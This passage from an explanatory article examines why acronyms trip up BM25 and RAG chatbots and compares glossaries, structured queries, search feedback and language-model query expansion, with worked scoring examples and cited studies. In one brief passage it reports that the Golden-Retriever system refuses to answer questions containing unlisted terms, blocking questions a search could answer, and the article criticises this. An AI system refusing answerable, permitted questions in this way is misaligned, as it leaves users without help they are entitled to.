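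| BM25, long forms added | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Dense retrieval | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Dense retrieval, long forms added | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.27 |

The long forms mostly moved datasets up the ranking, which helps a chatbot that passes on only ten results. Without the long forms, BM25 found almost the same share of datasets in its first 100 results, presumably because other keywords in the query already matched those datasets.

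Fourteen queries are too few to establish how large the effect is. Each query counts for 1/14, or 0.07, of the average, so the whole gain in BM25's recall@10 could come from one query that went from finding none of its datasets to finding all of them. The gain in recall@20 is equivalent to less than one and a half queries improving that much. Sun and colleagues report the comparison only for keyword queries, where they say the effect was strongest, and leave out the 28 queries phrased as research goals. The test does show that long forms can help both BM25 and dense retrieval, but it is too small to support the 140% improvement that the researchers calculate from the rise in recall@10.

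### The definition is in another passage

Writers usually spell out an acronym once and then use the short form. After introducing ROM, for example, an author can just write "ROM", as *Using compression to identify acronyms in text* describes. This works for someone who reads from the first page, but a search index splits the document into passages, and often only one of them contains both forms.

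Suppose an employee handbook opens with "Paid time off (PTO) covers holidays, sickness and personal days." Thirty pages later, it gives the rule, "Up to five days of PTO roll over into January." An employee asks, "Can I carry paid time off into next year?" Keyword search ranks the definition first because it contains "paid", "time" and "off". The rule shares only "into" with the question. The model then receives a passage that is about paid time off but doesn't answer the question.

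Overlapping passages rarely help, because an overlap of a few hundred tokens copies the definition no further than the next passage. In their paper on the acronym lookup tool *MadDog*, Pouran Ben Veyseh, Dernoncourt and colleagues (2021) point out that human readers also struggle when an acronym appears far from its definition in a long text, though readers can at least turn back to look for it.

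Some documents never define their acronyms, so the software has no definition to copy into later passages. Reviewers found 750 unexplained abbreviations in 100 discharge summaries from five Austrian clinics, according to *Structure, content, unsafe abbreviations, and completeness of discharge summaries*. Discharge summaries are letters to the patient's family doctor, who works outside the hospital.

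### Text processing changes the acronym

A stop list may delete "IT" after lower-casing has turned it into "it". An employee who asks for "IT training" then searches only for "training", so a passage on forklift training can match as well as one on IT training. Elastic's stop-word filter is case-sensitive by default, according to *Stop token filter*, so "IT" would be kept if the filter ran before lower-casing. Usually, though, lower-casing runs first.

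Elastic's default English list has only 33 words, but they include some busy acronyms.

| Acronym | After lower-casing | On Elastic's default stop list? | Effect on search |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT (information technology) | it | Yes | Disappears |
| OR (operating room, odds ratio) | or | Yes | Disappears |
| NO (nitric oxide) | no | Yes | Disappears |
| WHO (World Health Organization) | who | No | Matches the pronoun |
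| US (United States, ultrasound) | us | No | Matches the pronoun |

*The growth of acronyms in the scientific literature* (Barnett and Doubleday, 2020) ranks "OR" seventh and "NO" sixteenth among the most common acronyms in medical titles and abstracts.

If an index lower-cases "WHO" to "who" and doesn't remove it as a stop word, the acronym loses most of its weight. Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 passages in a health agency's collection mention the WHO, and that 300 contain "who" in any sense. An index that kept capitals would give "WHO" an IDF of 4.56. After lower-casing, the IDF is 1.20, and a passage about patients who smoke gets the same score for the word as a passage about the organisation.

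Full stops also cause failures. Lù's default rule, which discards single letters, drops "U.S." but keeps "US" as "us". The "US" in a question about "US holidays" therefore doesn't match the "U.S." in a passage headed "U.S. holidays". The textbook chapter *Tokens and Terms* suggests treating such pairs alike, so that a search for "IBM" also finds "I.B.M." Deleting the full stops does this, but the Stanford NLP Group (2008) warns that a search for "C.A.T." may then return every document that mentions a cat.

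A search for a short name can also match words that only resemble it. A search for the protein NOV on PubMed, the US government's database of medical papers, returned 3,668,093 results, according to *The case of Connective Tissue Growth Factor (CTGF)*. These included matches for "novel", "november" and "sp nov", a label for newly described species.

The Stanford group adds that such details often have little effect on overall performance when processing is consistent. The average scores in Lù's tests of stop lists fit this, but the lists mattered more on individual collections, including one of research papers on COVID-19. An average over general benchmarks is weak evidence of how a stop list would affect a helpdesk where half the questions contain "IT".

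### One acronym has several long forms

Keyword search can match an acronym exactly but in the wrong sense. Suppose a delivery driver asks the company chatbot, "What does PIP pay for?", meaning personal injury protection, part of some American car insurance. The company handbook also uses "PIP" for performance improvement plan, a formal process for staff whose work falls short. BM25 gives "PIP" the same IDF in both senses because the string is the same. If the passages on performance plans mention "PIP" more often than the one on insurance, they rank higher.

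Different terms can end up with the same acronym because there are few short combinations of letters. Only 17,576 three-letter combinations of capitals are possible, and Barnett and Doubleday found that medical papers had used 94% of them at least once. They searched 24.9 million titles and 18.2 million abstracts, counting any word in which at least half the characters were capitals as an acronym. Acronyms rose from 0.7 per 100 words in titles in 1950 to 2.4 in 2019, and from 0.4 per 100 words in abstracts in 1956 to 4.1 in 2019. Six of the twenty most common have several common meanings, such as "HR" for heart rate and hazard ratio. Barnett and Doubleday note that readers can usually tell the meaning from the sentence, but BM25 scores each word separately, so a search for "HR" can match either meaning.

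*A deep database of medical abbreviations and acronyms for natural language processing* (Grossman Liu et al., 2021) describes the largest inventory of medical abbreviations, which was built from eight existing lists and contains 104,057 abbreviations. Of these, 23% had more than one meaning and 7% had four or more. "PA" had 142, including physician assistant, Pennsylvania, psoriatic arthritis and pancreatic adenocarcinoma.

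Acronyms and other short forms are less ambiguous in practice than a list of their possible meanings suggests, because writers use some meanings far more than others. In a set of clinical notes described in *Normalizing acronyms and abbreviations to aid patient understanding of clinical texts*, 45% of the annotated uses were of short forms with at least two meanings. For more than half of those uses, the short form had one meaning that covered at least 80% of cases. "Pt", for example, meant "patient" 89% of the time and "physical therapy" 4% of the time.

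When one meaning of an acronym is dominant, keyword search works well for people who want that meaning but often misses passages that use the others. If "pt" appears once in each of 100 passages, in those proportions, and BM25 has nothing else to rank them by, there is about an 81% chance that the top five include no passage about physical therapy.

Acronyms can be ambiguous even in specialised collections. In a test prompt from *DACE For Railway Acronym Disambiguation* (2025), a language model has to work out what "EP" means in a line from a French railway document. It has more than ten choices, including a public inquiry, a private siding, a rainwater pipe, a project team and an employee's career interview, and it can also choose none of them.

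The other words in a question can help a search find the right meaning of an acronym. *"PRISM" Is Not All You Need* (Ning, Li and Kong, November 2026) examined AI papers whose titles begin with a short name and a colon. Many of these names are acronyms. PRISM is the name of 148 papers, on subjects as different as cell images and the safety of AI models. Two named papers on different topics were 4.33 times as likely to share a name in 2026 as in 2020–2022, while the chance for papers on the same topic barely changed. The chance for any one pair is still only about 3 in 100,000, excluding pairs with an author in common, but there are so many papers that 28,152 of the 144,523 named ones (19.5%) had a namesake.

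The researchers then searched the titles for 1,400 papers with shared names and 1,400 with unique names, matched by year, field and title length. Each query was the name plus three distinctive words that software took from the paper's abstract. BM25 put the right paper first for 85.1% of the unique names and 59.4% of the shared names.

To measure how much the three context words helped, Ning and colleagues made BM25 choose only among papers with the same name. It picked the right one 30.8% of the time with the name alone and 70.6% with the three words added. For example, "cytoplasmic", "perinuclear" and "lymphoblastic" were enough to find one paper on leukaemia cells among the 148 called PRISM. Context helped less when the papers had similar subjects. With two candidates, BM25 chose correctly 80.0% of the time when their topics differed and 66.9% when they were the same.

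These rates do not carry over directly to a chatbot. Titles are short, so a passage of ordinary text would give BM25 more context to match. But the clues came from the target paper's own abstract, and few people asking a question would think to include "perinuclear". The driver who asks only "What does PIP pay for?" gives BM25 almost no context, but adding "after a car accident" would probably bring up the insurance passage.

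### The acronym is private to an organisation

Most acronyms are too rare to be well known. Barnett and Doubleday counted 1.1 million different acronyms, and 79% appeared fewer than ten times. Companies also coin their own, which may never appear in public text.

Raghavan, Nychis and Murty (2026), in *X-SYNTH*, describe a salesman who received an email with the subject "Create FZ for PO" and a contract attached. At his company, "FZ" stands for "Formal Zone", the sales platform's term for a record of a new business opportunity. The researchers gave the salesman's activity log to Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, and asked it to find opportunities he should file. The model followed the account and the email thread, but it could not tell whether "FZ" was a document, a system or a step in a process, and it was unsure whether "PO" meant "purchase order" or "project owner". It concluded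 there was nothing to file.

The researchers' system worked out both meanings, "FZ" from 47 earlier interactions in the salesman's history. The researchers work for the company that developed the system, and they attribute much of its advantage over the unaided model to company vocabulary. However, they give only one example and don't measure how much of the gap vocabulary explains. A stronger general model would probably have the same difficulty with "FZ", since the meaning is used only inside the company.

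Keyword search works well for a private acronym such as "FZ" when the question and the passage both use it. The string is rare, so it has a high IDF, and a question that contains it will find the passages that contain it, whatever it means. The search can miss the right passage when a new employee asks, "How do I record a sales opportunity?" and the instructions say "Create an FZ." A language model could supply the missing words for a public acronym like "FMLA" from general knowledge, but it would have to guess at "FZ", and a wrong guess would lead the search to the wrong passages.

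Hospital records suggest that local abbreviations are common. *Diagnosis decoded* reports at least one abbreviation in 92.0% of the diagnosis sections it covers, and the rare ones were often specific to one specialty, hospital or physician. An Australian audit in *Auto-expansion software prompting reduces abbreviation use in electronic hospital discharge letters* found 350 different abbreviations in 200 letters, 49% of them used just once. Grossman Liu and colleagues combined eight abbreviation lists partly because lists compiled at one institution had worked poorly at others.

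### Reports from working systems

There is little direct evidence from deployed chatbots. Brehme, Dornauer and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Industry*, interviewed 13 people who had built RAG systems at companies. One, who worked on software for local governments, said that the same abbreviation meant different things in different documents, which made it hard to retrieve the right meaning. That team replaced its vector database, the usual store for dense retrieval, with a knowledge graph, which stores defined entities and the links between them.

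One project in 13 mentioned this problem, but that doesn't show how common it is. The interviewers mostly asked open questions, so the other twelve may have had the same problem and not thought to mention it. They may also not have met it yet, because all but one of the projects were still at the development or prototype stage.

*Rationale-Augmented Retrieval with Constrained LLM Re-Ranking for Task Discovery* (Wei, 2025) describes a search tool for staff of Head Start, the US government's early-childhood programme for low-income families. Staff have to find the right function among more than 150 in their software, and function names include "ASQ-3", "IFSP" and "CACFP". The tool combines keyword matching, dense retrieval and spelling correction with explanations taken from developers' test cases, and a language model reorders the results. It put a relevant function in the top five for 94%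 of test queries.

Wei attributes 15% of the tool's misses to abbreviations that appeared in neither the function descriptions nor the test cases. A search for "DECA", the Devereux Early Childhood Assessment, failed for this reason. A larger share, 45%, came from ordinary queries such as "track child outcomes", whose words no test case had covered.

The 15% figure is based on little evidence. Wei held out a fifth of about 80 queries for testing, so a 94% success rate means one miss among about 16. The published breakdown of 45%, 30%, 15% and 10% would need about twenty misses. Wei gives no count, but the misses probably include some from outside the test set. They also come from a system that already used dense retrieval and a language model. Keyword matching alone found a relevant function in the top five for only 75% of queries, and abbreviations could account for a larger or smaller share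 of those failures.

Wei also simulated a policy change by adding five functions with unfamiliar names, including "BRIGANCE" and "HELP", the second of which becomes an ordinary word when software lower-cases it. For queries about the new functions, the top-five success rate fell from 94% to 67%, then recovered to 91% after a developer wrote two or three test cases for each function, explaining what the name meant.

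## Glossaries and synonym lists

Wei's search tool could handle the unfamiliar function names once a developer had written down what they meant. A glossary does the same for a whole collection, as a maintained list that maps acronyms and terms to their long forms, synonyms or definitions. The handbook question "Do I still earn PTO while on FMLA?" would need only two entries, one mapping "PTO" to "annual leave" and the other mapping "FMLA" to "family and medical leave".

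### Adding words to the question

The simplest way to use a glossary is to expand the question and leave the index alone. The software does this in four steps:

1. Look for glossary terms in the question.
2. If a term has several meanings, choose the one that fits.
3. Add the term's long form and synonyms to the question.
4. Search with the longer question.

In the handbook question, the first step finds "PTO" and "FMLA". Each has only one meaning in this glossary, so the third step adds "annual leave" and "family and medical leave". If the search engine drops "on" and "and" as stop words and counts each word of the question once, the question gains four new words.

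| Added word | Passages containing it | IDF | Times in passage A | Points for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| annual | 15 | 4.17 | 1 | 4.17 |
| leave (also "leaves", "leaving") | 60 | 2.81 | 2 | 3.86 |
| family | 10 | 4.56 | 1 | 4.56 |
| medical | 25 | 3.67 | 1 | 3.67 |

Passage A's score rises from 0 to about 16.3, while B's stays at 5.35 because B contains none of the new words. A passage on who qualifies for family and medical leave would score about 11.0 if it used the phrase once, so A should come first. "Earn" still doesn't match "accrue", but A now scores above B without that match.

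If the software lower-cases a question before looking up its terms in the glossary, the entry for "IT" adds "information technology" to every question that contains "it". Exact matching also misses misspelt terms. An, Ding and colleagues (2024) therefore used a language model to pick out the jargon in *Golden-Retriever*, a question-answering system for engineers developed at the University of California, Merced, and the storage company Western Digital. They tested this step on questions containing made-up abbreviations. Llama 3, an open model from Meta, found every abbreviation in 90 to 100% of the questions with two to five of them, but in only 70% of the questions with one. A plain lookup never misses a listed term that the user types correctly, so it makes sense to run the lookup first and then use a model to find any remaining terms.

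Some glossaries also contain definitions, which are riskier to add to a keyword search. In an example from Sousa, Mello and colleagues (2025), *Bisecting K-Means in RAG for Enhancing Question-Answering Tasks Performance in Telecommunications*, "LLDP" is expanded to "Link Layer Discovery Protocol", which is harmless. "Transport Network" adds a definition that ends with "bandwidth for customer services". BM25 would then also search for "customer" and "services", and passages about customer service would score higher. A dense retriever would probably suffer less, because it embeds the whole text together.

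### When more synonyms make the ranking worse

Suppose someone adds "vacation" to the entry for "PTO", and three passages contain that word. The synonym is correct, but because it is rare its IDF is 5.66, well above the 3.89 of "PTO" itself. A passage announcing a vacation photo contest now outranks passage B, which mentions "PTO" twice. Another passage rises even further:

> Passage D: "In this handbook, the terms PTO, annual leave and vacation all mean the same thing."

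D gets points for every name and scores 16.5, slightly more than A. It doesn't mention family and medical leave, but the search counted the other half of the question three times. Plain expansion therefore gives too much weight to rare synonyms and to things with many names.

A structured query avoids both faults by treating all the names of one thing as a single word. Darwish and Oard, in *Probabilistic Structured Query Methods*, set out the calculation, which needs only two changes to the BM25 formula:

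> f = the number of times any of the names occurs in the passage
>
> n = the number of passages that contain at least one of the names

The software also has to match "annual leave" as a phrase. Suppose 14 passages contain that phrase, and D is the only passage with more than one of the three names. Then 35 passages contain at least one name, and the group's IDF is 3.34. If nine passages contain "family and medical leave", its group has an IDF of 4.66.

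| Passage | Plain expansion | Structured query |
|---|---|---|
| A (the answer) | 16.3 | 8.0 |
| D (lists the names) | 16.5 | 5.2 |
| B (booking days off) | 5.35 | 4.6 |

A now wins clearly because it mentions both of the things the employee asked about.

The method comes from cross-language search, where a dictionary often offers several translations of one word. Pirkola (1998), in *The Effects of Query Structure and Dictionary Setups*, translated Finnish queries on health topics into English with a general and a medical dictionary, and grouped the translations of each word. The best of these queries did almost as well as the original English ones. Pirkola, Puolamäki and Järvelin (2003), in *Applying query structuring in cross-language retrieval*, translated English queries into Finnish and again found that grouped queries did markedly better than ungrouped ones.

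Kekäläinen and Järvelin (2000), in *The Co-Effects of Query Structure and Expansion on Retrieval Performance*, tested the same idea within one language. They took 30 requests for Finnish newspaper articles and expanded them from a thesaurus, first with synonyms alone and finally with narrower and related terms as well. The largest expansion lengthened the average plain query from 6 search words to 62. They measured the share of the top results that were relevant, averaged over list lengths from 1 to 50.

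| Type of query | No expansion | Synonyms | Largest expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every word counted separately | 0.477 | 0.440 | 0.408 |
| User's own words given double weight | 0.443 | 0.463 | 0.452 |
| Names of one concept counted as one term | 0.450 | 0.505 | 0.555 |

Giving the user's own words double weight is easier but barely helped. The gain from grouping was statistically significant for the largest expansion but not for synonyms alone. The test also favoured expansion, because the researchers chose requests that the thesaurus could expand and had used the concepts in the requests as the starting point for the thesaurus. A company's glossary would fit its users' questions less closely.

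*Boolean versus ranked querying for biomedical systematic reviews* reports that plain query expansion did not improve the results of a ranked search. The researchers matched phrases in each query to a medical thesaurus and added all the terms from the matching entries.

### Adding words to the passages

The software can instead add the alternative names to the passages, as Sun and colleagues did when they wrote long forms into their dataset descriptions. In the handbook, it would add "PTO" wherever a passage says "annual leave" or "vacation", and "FMLA" wherever one says "family and medical leave". The employee's question then needs no expansion. Adding the names to the passages also groups them automatically, so "PTO" now occurs in 35 passages and has an IDF of 3.34, and passage A scores about 8.0, as it did with the structured query.

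| | Expanding the question | Expanding the passages |
|---|---|---|
| Extra work for each question | A lookup and a few more postings lists | None |
| When the glossary changes | Nothing to rebuild | Re-index the affected passages |
| Removing a bad entry | Works from the next question | Needs re-indexing again |
| Text available for choosing a meaning | The question | The whole document |

According to Darwish and Oard, systems usually merge the variants in the index when the mappings are known in advance, but must expand at query time when the right match depends on the query. Query-side expansion is a better starting point for a new glossary, which will need many corrections. Index-side expansion becomes more attractive as the glossary stabilizes, particularly when documents use an acronym in several senses, because the software can use the surrounding pages to determine which sense applies.

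Adding synonyms to both the passages and the question makes BM25 count one idea several times, the fault that structured queries remove. If every passage that mentions one name for PTO now contains all three, and the question also contains all three, each of those passages gets 3 × 3.34, or about 10 points, for one idea.

Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging the Language Gap* describes a system that adds synonyms to both queries and documents. The company's staff may search for "PAA" when the document says "Prisma Access Agent". The system stores three versions of each document: an embedding of the original text, an embedding of the text with synonyms added, and a keyword index of the expanded text. It searches all three and combines the results. Engineers keep the synonyms in a separate store, so they can add one without redeploying the software and can choose to re-index the affected documents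 at the same time.

The final ranking may weaken the glossary's effect because it mainly compares the user's unexpanded question with the embedding of the original document. If the embedding model doesn't know what "PAA" means, a passage that the synonym search found could still drop out at that stage. Palo Alto Networks says the answers have become more accurate but gives no measurements.

### How much glossaries improve answers

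The most quoted test is in *Telco-RAG* (Bornea, Ayed and colleagues, 2024), which describes a chatbot for the mobile network standards published by 3GPP, an international partnership of standards bodies. The researchers turned 3GPP's official vocabulary into two dictionaries, one of abbreviations and one of technical terms. Their software adds the matching entries to a question before the search. They tested it on multiple-choice questions about telecom terminology.

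| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Language model without retrieval | 80.2% |
| Ordinary RAG | 84.8% |
| Telco-RAG, with the glossary | 90.8% |

The glossary version made about two-fifths fewer errors than ordinary RAG, but better retrieval may account for only part of that. Telco-RAG also puts the definitions into the prompt from which the model writes its answer. The questions test whether the model understands abbreviations and terms, so a definition in the prompt may often be enough to answer one, whatever the search finds. Telco-RAG also differed from ordinary RAG in using a reworded prompt and a router, a small neural network that picks which parts of the standards to search. In a separate test, the new prompt alone raised accuracy by 4.6 points on average.

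Testing a version of the system that searches with the original question and puts the definitions only in the prompt could separate these effects, but Bornea and colleagues don't report such a test. They also used only dense retrieval, so their results give little evidence of how much a glossary helps BM25. Adding the long forms probably helps a word-matching search more than a dense one.

The same group extended the system a year later in *Telco-oRAG* (Bornea, Ayed and colleagues, 2025). A language model rephrases the question, then the system appends the glossary entries and searches both the standards and the web. In the paper's example, a question mentions "PRACH" and "NR", and the glossary adds "Physical Random Access Channel" for the first and "Fifth generation radio access technology" for the second. The usual long form of NR, "New Radio", came from the language model's rephrasing.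 An official glossary can explain a term without including the words that documents use for it.

The 2025 paper reports the same three percentages for the 500 terminology questions, so it does not add independent evidence for the glossary. It also compares Telco-oRAG with Telco-RAG on other 3GPP questions. Telco-oRAG answered 76.2% of the questions on detailed specifications correctly, compared with 75.4% for Telco-RAG. On overviews of the standards, it answered 83.9% correctly, compared with 78.9%. Both systems use the glossary, so the gains must come from something else. The researchers credit web search for much of the improvement on overviews.

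Sousa and colleagues also used two dictionaries to expand questions about 3GPP standards. Retrieval and further training together raised the accuracy of Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, by as much as 34.4%, but the team didn't measure how much of the gain came from the glossary. In their published algorithm, the search uses an embedding of the original question, and the expanded question goes only into the prompt. If the software follows that algorithm, the glossary can't have changed which passages the search found.

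An and colleagues tested Golden-Retriever on one company's private vocabulary. They begin with a question about the "PUC architecture" of memory chips, in which an ordinary RAG system interpreted "PUC" as "Process-Unit-Controller" instead of "Peripheral Under Cell". Golden-Retriever finds the jargon in a question, has a language model choose the question's context from a fixed list, looks up each term in a database, and adds the context and definitions to the question.

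The test used 58 quiz questions from training material for new engineers. Llama 3 answered 21.2 correctly on average without retrieval, 27.0 with ordinary RAG and 38.0 with Golden-Retriever. On one ten-question quiz, ordinary RAG did worse than no retrieval, scoring 2.0 against 3.6, while Golden-Retriever scored 6.0. As with Telco-RAG, the gain can't be attributed to the glossary alone, because Golden-Retriever also adds summaries written by a language model to the document collection before anyone asks a question.

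For decades, PubMed has compared searches with a much larger vocabulary, Medical Subject Headings (MeSH), which is a standard list of medical topics. According to the NLM Technical Bulletin's *PubMed's Automatic Term Mapping Enhanced* (2004), a search for "hay fever" looks for papers that have the matching subject heading or contain the words. *A tutorial on information retrieval* gives the example of "high blood pressure", which PubMed maps to "hypertension" and to narrower headings such as "Hypertension, Renal".

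PubMed combines these terms with OR, and the tutorial describes a version that listed the newest papers first. Extra synonyms can add irrelevant papers to such a list, but those papers can't push a good one down by scoring higher. A researcher can scroll through a long list, but a chatbot with room for five passages depends much more on how the results are ranked.

### Choosing between meanings

A glossary may list "PIP" as both "personal injury protection" and "performance improvement plan". A delivery driver who asks "What does PIP pay for?" means the first. If the software adds both long forms to the question, passages on performance plans score at least as high as before.

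Grouping all of an acronym's meanings as one term can also leave the acronym with almost no effect on the ranking. Suppose a clinic's collection has 1,000 passages, of which 20 mention physical therapy and 600 contain "patient". If the glossary gives both as meanings of "pt", a structured query counts at least 600 passages for the group, and its IDF falls to about 0.5, compared with 3.89 for physical therapy alone.

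Darwish and Oard measured this problem by searching 383,872 Arabic news articles with 50 English queries. They scored the results by average precision, which is higher when relevant articles rank near the top. With only the most likely translation of each word, the score was 0.16. Pirkola's method reached 0.19 when it added a few other likely translations, but fell to 0.01 when it used every translation in their combined dictionaries.

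To fix this, they multiplied each translation's counts by the probability that it was the right one. The score then stayed at 0.19 even when they included every translation. In the clinic example, if the question makes physical therapy 90% likely to be the intended meaning, the weighted count is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 600, or 78 passages, and the IDF is about 2.5. A developer can get rough probabilities by counting how often each meaning occurs in the documents, although people may not ask about the meanings in the same proportions.

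The software can also use the context to choose one of an acronym's meanings. SNCF, the French national railway, set this as a competition task, with short extracts from its technical documents and 2 to 13 possible meanings for each acronym. The winning entry, described in *DACE For Railway Acronym Disambiguation*, looks up the acronym in a dictionary compiled from railway glossaries, SNCF documents and the training examples, then gives a language model the extract, the possible meanings and the dictionary entries. When the acronym also appears in the training data, the prompt includes up to six similar extracts, some where a given meaning is right and some where it is wrong.

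The software switched to a stricter prompt for acronyms that were missing from the training data and had similarly worded options. This raised the F1 score of one model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 0.857 to 0.894. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1. Combining several models brought the score to 0.907.

In 13.8% of the training extracts, none of the listed meanings was right. Software that always picks an entry would have added the wrong words to these extracts, so it needs the option of adding nothing. The competition used extracts from documents, which makes it closer to expanding an index than to expanding a question. A question as short as the driver's gives the software much less context for choosing a meaning.

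### Asking the user

When the question doesn't make an acronym's meaning clear, the chatbot can ask, "Do you mean personal injury protection or a performance improvement plan?" It is hard to know when to ask, because people tire of repeated questions.

In *A Small Model Asks Better*, IBM researchers He, Popa and Danilevsky (2026) compared how well models distinguish ambiguous questions from ones that only look ambiguous, such as a question about "this division" from someone who has already named the division. They assembled 3,892 conversations that included both kinds. On 383 test conversations, GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 OpenAI model, recognised 93.3% of the ambiguous questions but correctly left alone only 48.1% of the ones that merely looked ambiguous. The older GPT-4o recognised only 48.1% of the ambiguous questions but correctly left alone 92.4% of the others.

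A small 3-billion-parameter model that the researchers trained on the rest of the conversations scored 91.3% and 96.2%. The test conversations came from the same process as the training ones, which favours that model, although a sister model still led on questions about banking and telecoms. Very few developers will train a model for this, but they could still use the test questions to find out which way their chosen model errs.

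He and colleagues run their check twice, once on the conversation alone and again after the search, when the retrieved passages may reveal several possible answers. The second check can fail for acronyms. If all five passages retrieved for "PIP" are about performance plans, they contain no sign of another meaning. A glossary with two entries for "PIP" would show the ambiguity before the search.

The reference replies from He and colleagues include a short answer for each option when there are two or three, so the driver would learn what the insurance covers without a second message. They only list the options when there are four to eight, and ask an open question when there are more.

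### Gaps and upkeep

Glossaries mostly list the names of things. Few would map "earn" to "accrue", so they don't help when a question differs from the passage only in its verbs or everyday phrasing. Even MeSH has such gaps. In an exercise in the National Library of Medicine's *Using PubMed in Evidence-Based Practice*, neither "gut" nor "gut health" maps to a heading, so learners have to try other phrases, such as "gastrointestinal microbiome".

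Adding synonyms to PubMed's built-in ones finds some of the papers its search misses. Griffon, Chebil and colleagues added synonyms from a larger medical vocabulary and found new papers for 45.5% of their queries (*Performance evaluation of unified medical language system®'s synonyms expansion to query PubMed*, 2012). They had picked queries that would show a difference, so the gain on ordinary searches would be smaller. Mean precision was 48.4%, so roughly half of the results were irrelevant. Among the additional papers that did not yet have subject headings, 82% were less than four months old.

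Because a list is never complete, the software should use it to widen a search, not to exclude passages. In *Domain-Specific Retrieval for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Takabatake, Martono and colleagues discarded every passage that contained none of the query's keywords or their machine-written synonyms, which left no relevant passages for some queries.

If a term is missing from its dictionary, Golden-Retriever refuses to answer and tells the user to check the spelling or ask the knowledge base manager to add the term. This alerts people to missing entries, but it also blocks questions that an ordinary search could answer. An employee who asks about an unlisted term such as "FZ" would get a refusal even if the instructions used it throughout. It would be better to run the search anyway and report the missing entry separately.

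Large synonym lists can also add too many terms. According to *PubMed Mapping Tester*, a search for "covid-19" also looks for COVID-19 vaccines, serotherapy and testing. The NYU Health Sciences Library's *PubMed* guide warns that the mapping sometimes adds irrelevant terms and can make a search hard to reproduce. PubMed users can see the expanded search, and the National Library of Medicine's *Module 2* explains where to find it. A user who typed "emergency room" can see there that PubMed mapped it to the heading "emergency service, hospital". Most chatbot users never see the expanded question, so developers need to log it to find bad entries in the list.

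A company's own synonym list needs the same scrutiny. Palo Alto Networks' published examples include "Jupiter" as a synonym of "PAA". Its software adds each term to documents that contain the other, so a passage about anything else called Jupiter would also gain "PAA". The entry for "NPN" lists only "NPN Actor", which doesn't spell out the acronym, so a search for the full name would still miss passages that say only "NPN".

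The company updates its list from user feedback, but users can't report a passage they never saw. The software can find some of the gaps by checking questions against the keyword index and logging every acronym that occurs in no passage, such as "FMLA", which the handbook never uses. The administrator can then add the missing entries. This won't catch acronyms that the documents use in some passages and spell out in others, such as "PTO". To find those, someone has to search for the long forms and compare the results with those for the acronyms.

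## Query expansion by search feedback and by language models

Someone has to write every entry in a glossary, and few glossaries would list "accrue" as another word for "earn". Software can also expand a question without a glossary, by taking extra words from the first results of a search, as search engines have done since the 1970s, or by generating them with a language model. Both methods sometimes add the wrong words, and the user rarely sees this.

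### Taking words from the first results

Pseudo-relevance feedback searches with the original question, assumes that the first few passages it finds are relevant, adds their most prominent words to the question, and searches again. It is called "pseudo" because nobody has checked that those passages are relevant.

Feedback can help when the definition of an acronym is in a different passage from the answer. For "Can I carry paid time off into next year?", the first search ranks the definition of "Paid time off (PTO)" above the rule that days of PTO roll over into January. Feedback adds "PTO" and "days" from the definition to the query, so the second search can match both words in the rule.

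Joseph Rocchio's formula of 1971 treats the question and each passage as a list of word weights:

> new weight = α × weight in the question + β × average weight in the first k passages

The full formula also subtracts the weights of words in passages that the user has marked as irrelevant. The pseudo version usually drops that part, since nobody has marked any. RM3, which a University of Massachusetts team used at TREC in 2004, does much the same with probabilities:

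> new weight = λ × P(word | question) + (1 − λ) × the sum, over the first k passages, of P(word | passage) × P(passage | question)

P(word | passage) is roughly the word's share of the passage. P(passage | question) gives more influence to passages that matched the question well. λ sets how much weight the original question keeps in the expanded query.

Feedback fails on "Do I still earn PTO while on FMLA?" because the first search returns the wrong passages. Without its common words, the question consists of "earn", "PTO" and "FMLA", each with a weight of one third. Suppose the first five passages are all about booking days off, each mentions "PTO" twice in 15 words, and the software weights them equally with λ at 0.5. The new weight of "PTO" is 0.5 × 0.333 + 0.5 × 0.133, or 0.233, while "earn" and "FMLA" fall to 0.167. If each of the five passages contains "manager" once, that word is added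 to the query with a weight of 0.033. "Family", "medical" and "annual" are not added. The second search therefore favours passages about booking days off even more, and passage A, which has the answer, still scores zero.

Researchers call this query drift. Barron, Trotter and colleagues (2026), in *Generated Query Expansion Still Helps Strong Sparse Retrieval*, warn that feedback can amplify the errors of the first search when its results mix several readings of the question. A search for "PIP" that returns four passages on performance plans and one on insurance would drift towards performance plans. Their comparison of BM25 with and without RM3 shows how uneven the benefit is:

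| Collection | nDCG@10, BM25 | nDCG@10, RM3 | Recall@100, BM25 | Recall@100, RM3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFCorpus (medical) | 0.323 | 0.347 | 0.246 | 0.323 |
| TREC-COVID (research papers) | 0.570 | 0.564 | 0.109 | 0.117 |
| SciDocs (research papers) | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.348 | 0.362 |

RM3 had the highest recall on NFCorpus of any system tested, including several neural ones, but it made almost no difference in the first ten results on the other two collections. Li, Nie and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with Rocchio's method in *Automatic In-Domain Exemplar Construction and LLM-Based Refinement of Multi-LLM Expansions*. It found more relevant passages deep in the list for web searches but made the top of the list worse on two other collections. Feedback therefore suits a system that sends a hundred passages to a reranker better than a chatbot that gives only the first five to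 its language model.

### Asking a language model for the words

Search feedback can add only words that appear in the first results, while a language model can add others. Developers have the model write these words in three forms.

The simplest way to expand a query with a language model is to ask it for keywords, as Jagerman, Zhuang and colleagues (2023) did in *Query Expansion by Prompting Large Language Models*. In one variant, they also showed the model the top three results of the first search, which combines the model's knowledge with search feedback. Weller, Lo and colleagues (2023), in *When do Generative Query and Document Expansions Fail?*, instructed the model to spell out acronyms in one of their prompts.

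**A pseudo-document** is a short passage that answers the question as a real document might. Wang, Yang and Wei (2023), in *Query2doc*, had a model write one and added it to the question before searching. For the handbook question, a model might write:

> "Under the Family and Medical Leave Act, employees do not usually accrue paid time off while they are on unpaid leave."

This answer is wrong for this company, whose handbook lets staff keep accruing. But it contains "family", "medical", "leave", "accrue" and "employees", which all appear in passage A. The table assumes that "accrue" occurs in 6 of the handbook's 1,000 passages and "employees" in 150, and that the search engine drops stop words and counts a word each time it appears in the query.

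| Query | Passage A (the answer) | Passage B (booking days off) |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0 | 5.35 |
| Question once, then the pseudo-document | 22.9 | 9.7 |
| Question five times, then the pseudo-document | 22.9 | 31.1 |

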